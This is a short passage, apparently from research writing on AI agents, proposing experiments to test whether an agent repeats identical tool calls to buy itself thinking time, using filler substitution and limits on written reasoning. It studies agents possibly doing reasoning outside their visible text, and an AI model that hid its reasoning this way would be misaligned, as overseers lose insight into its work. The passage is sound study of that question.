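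To test for stalling, researchers could count calls that exactly repeat an earlier one with no change to the files in between, as the counterpart of cycles. They could then replace the result of each repeated call with the same text or an equal length of filler. If the agent does as well with filler as with the text, but worse when the call is removed, the call probably helped by giving the agent time. If the agent repeats calls to gain time, limiting its written reasoning should make them more common, because it would lose a more efficient way of thinking. If they stay equally common, they are more likely to come from imitation or habit.
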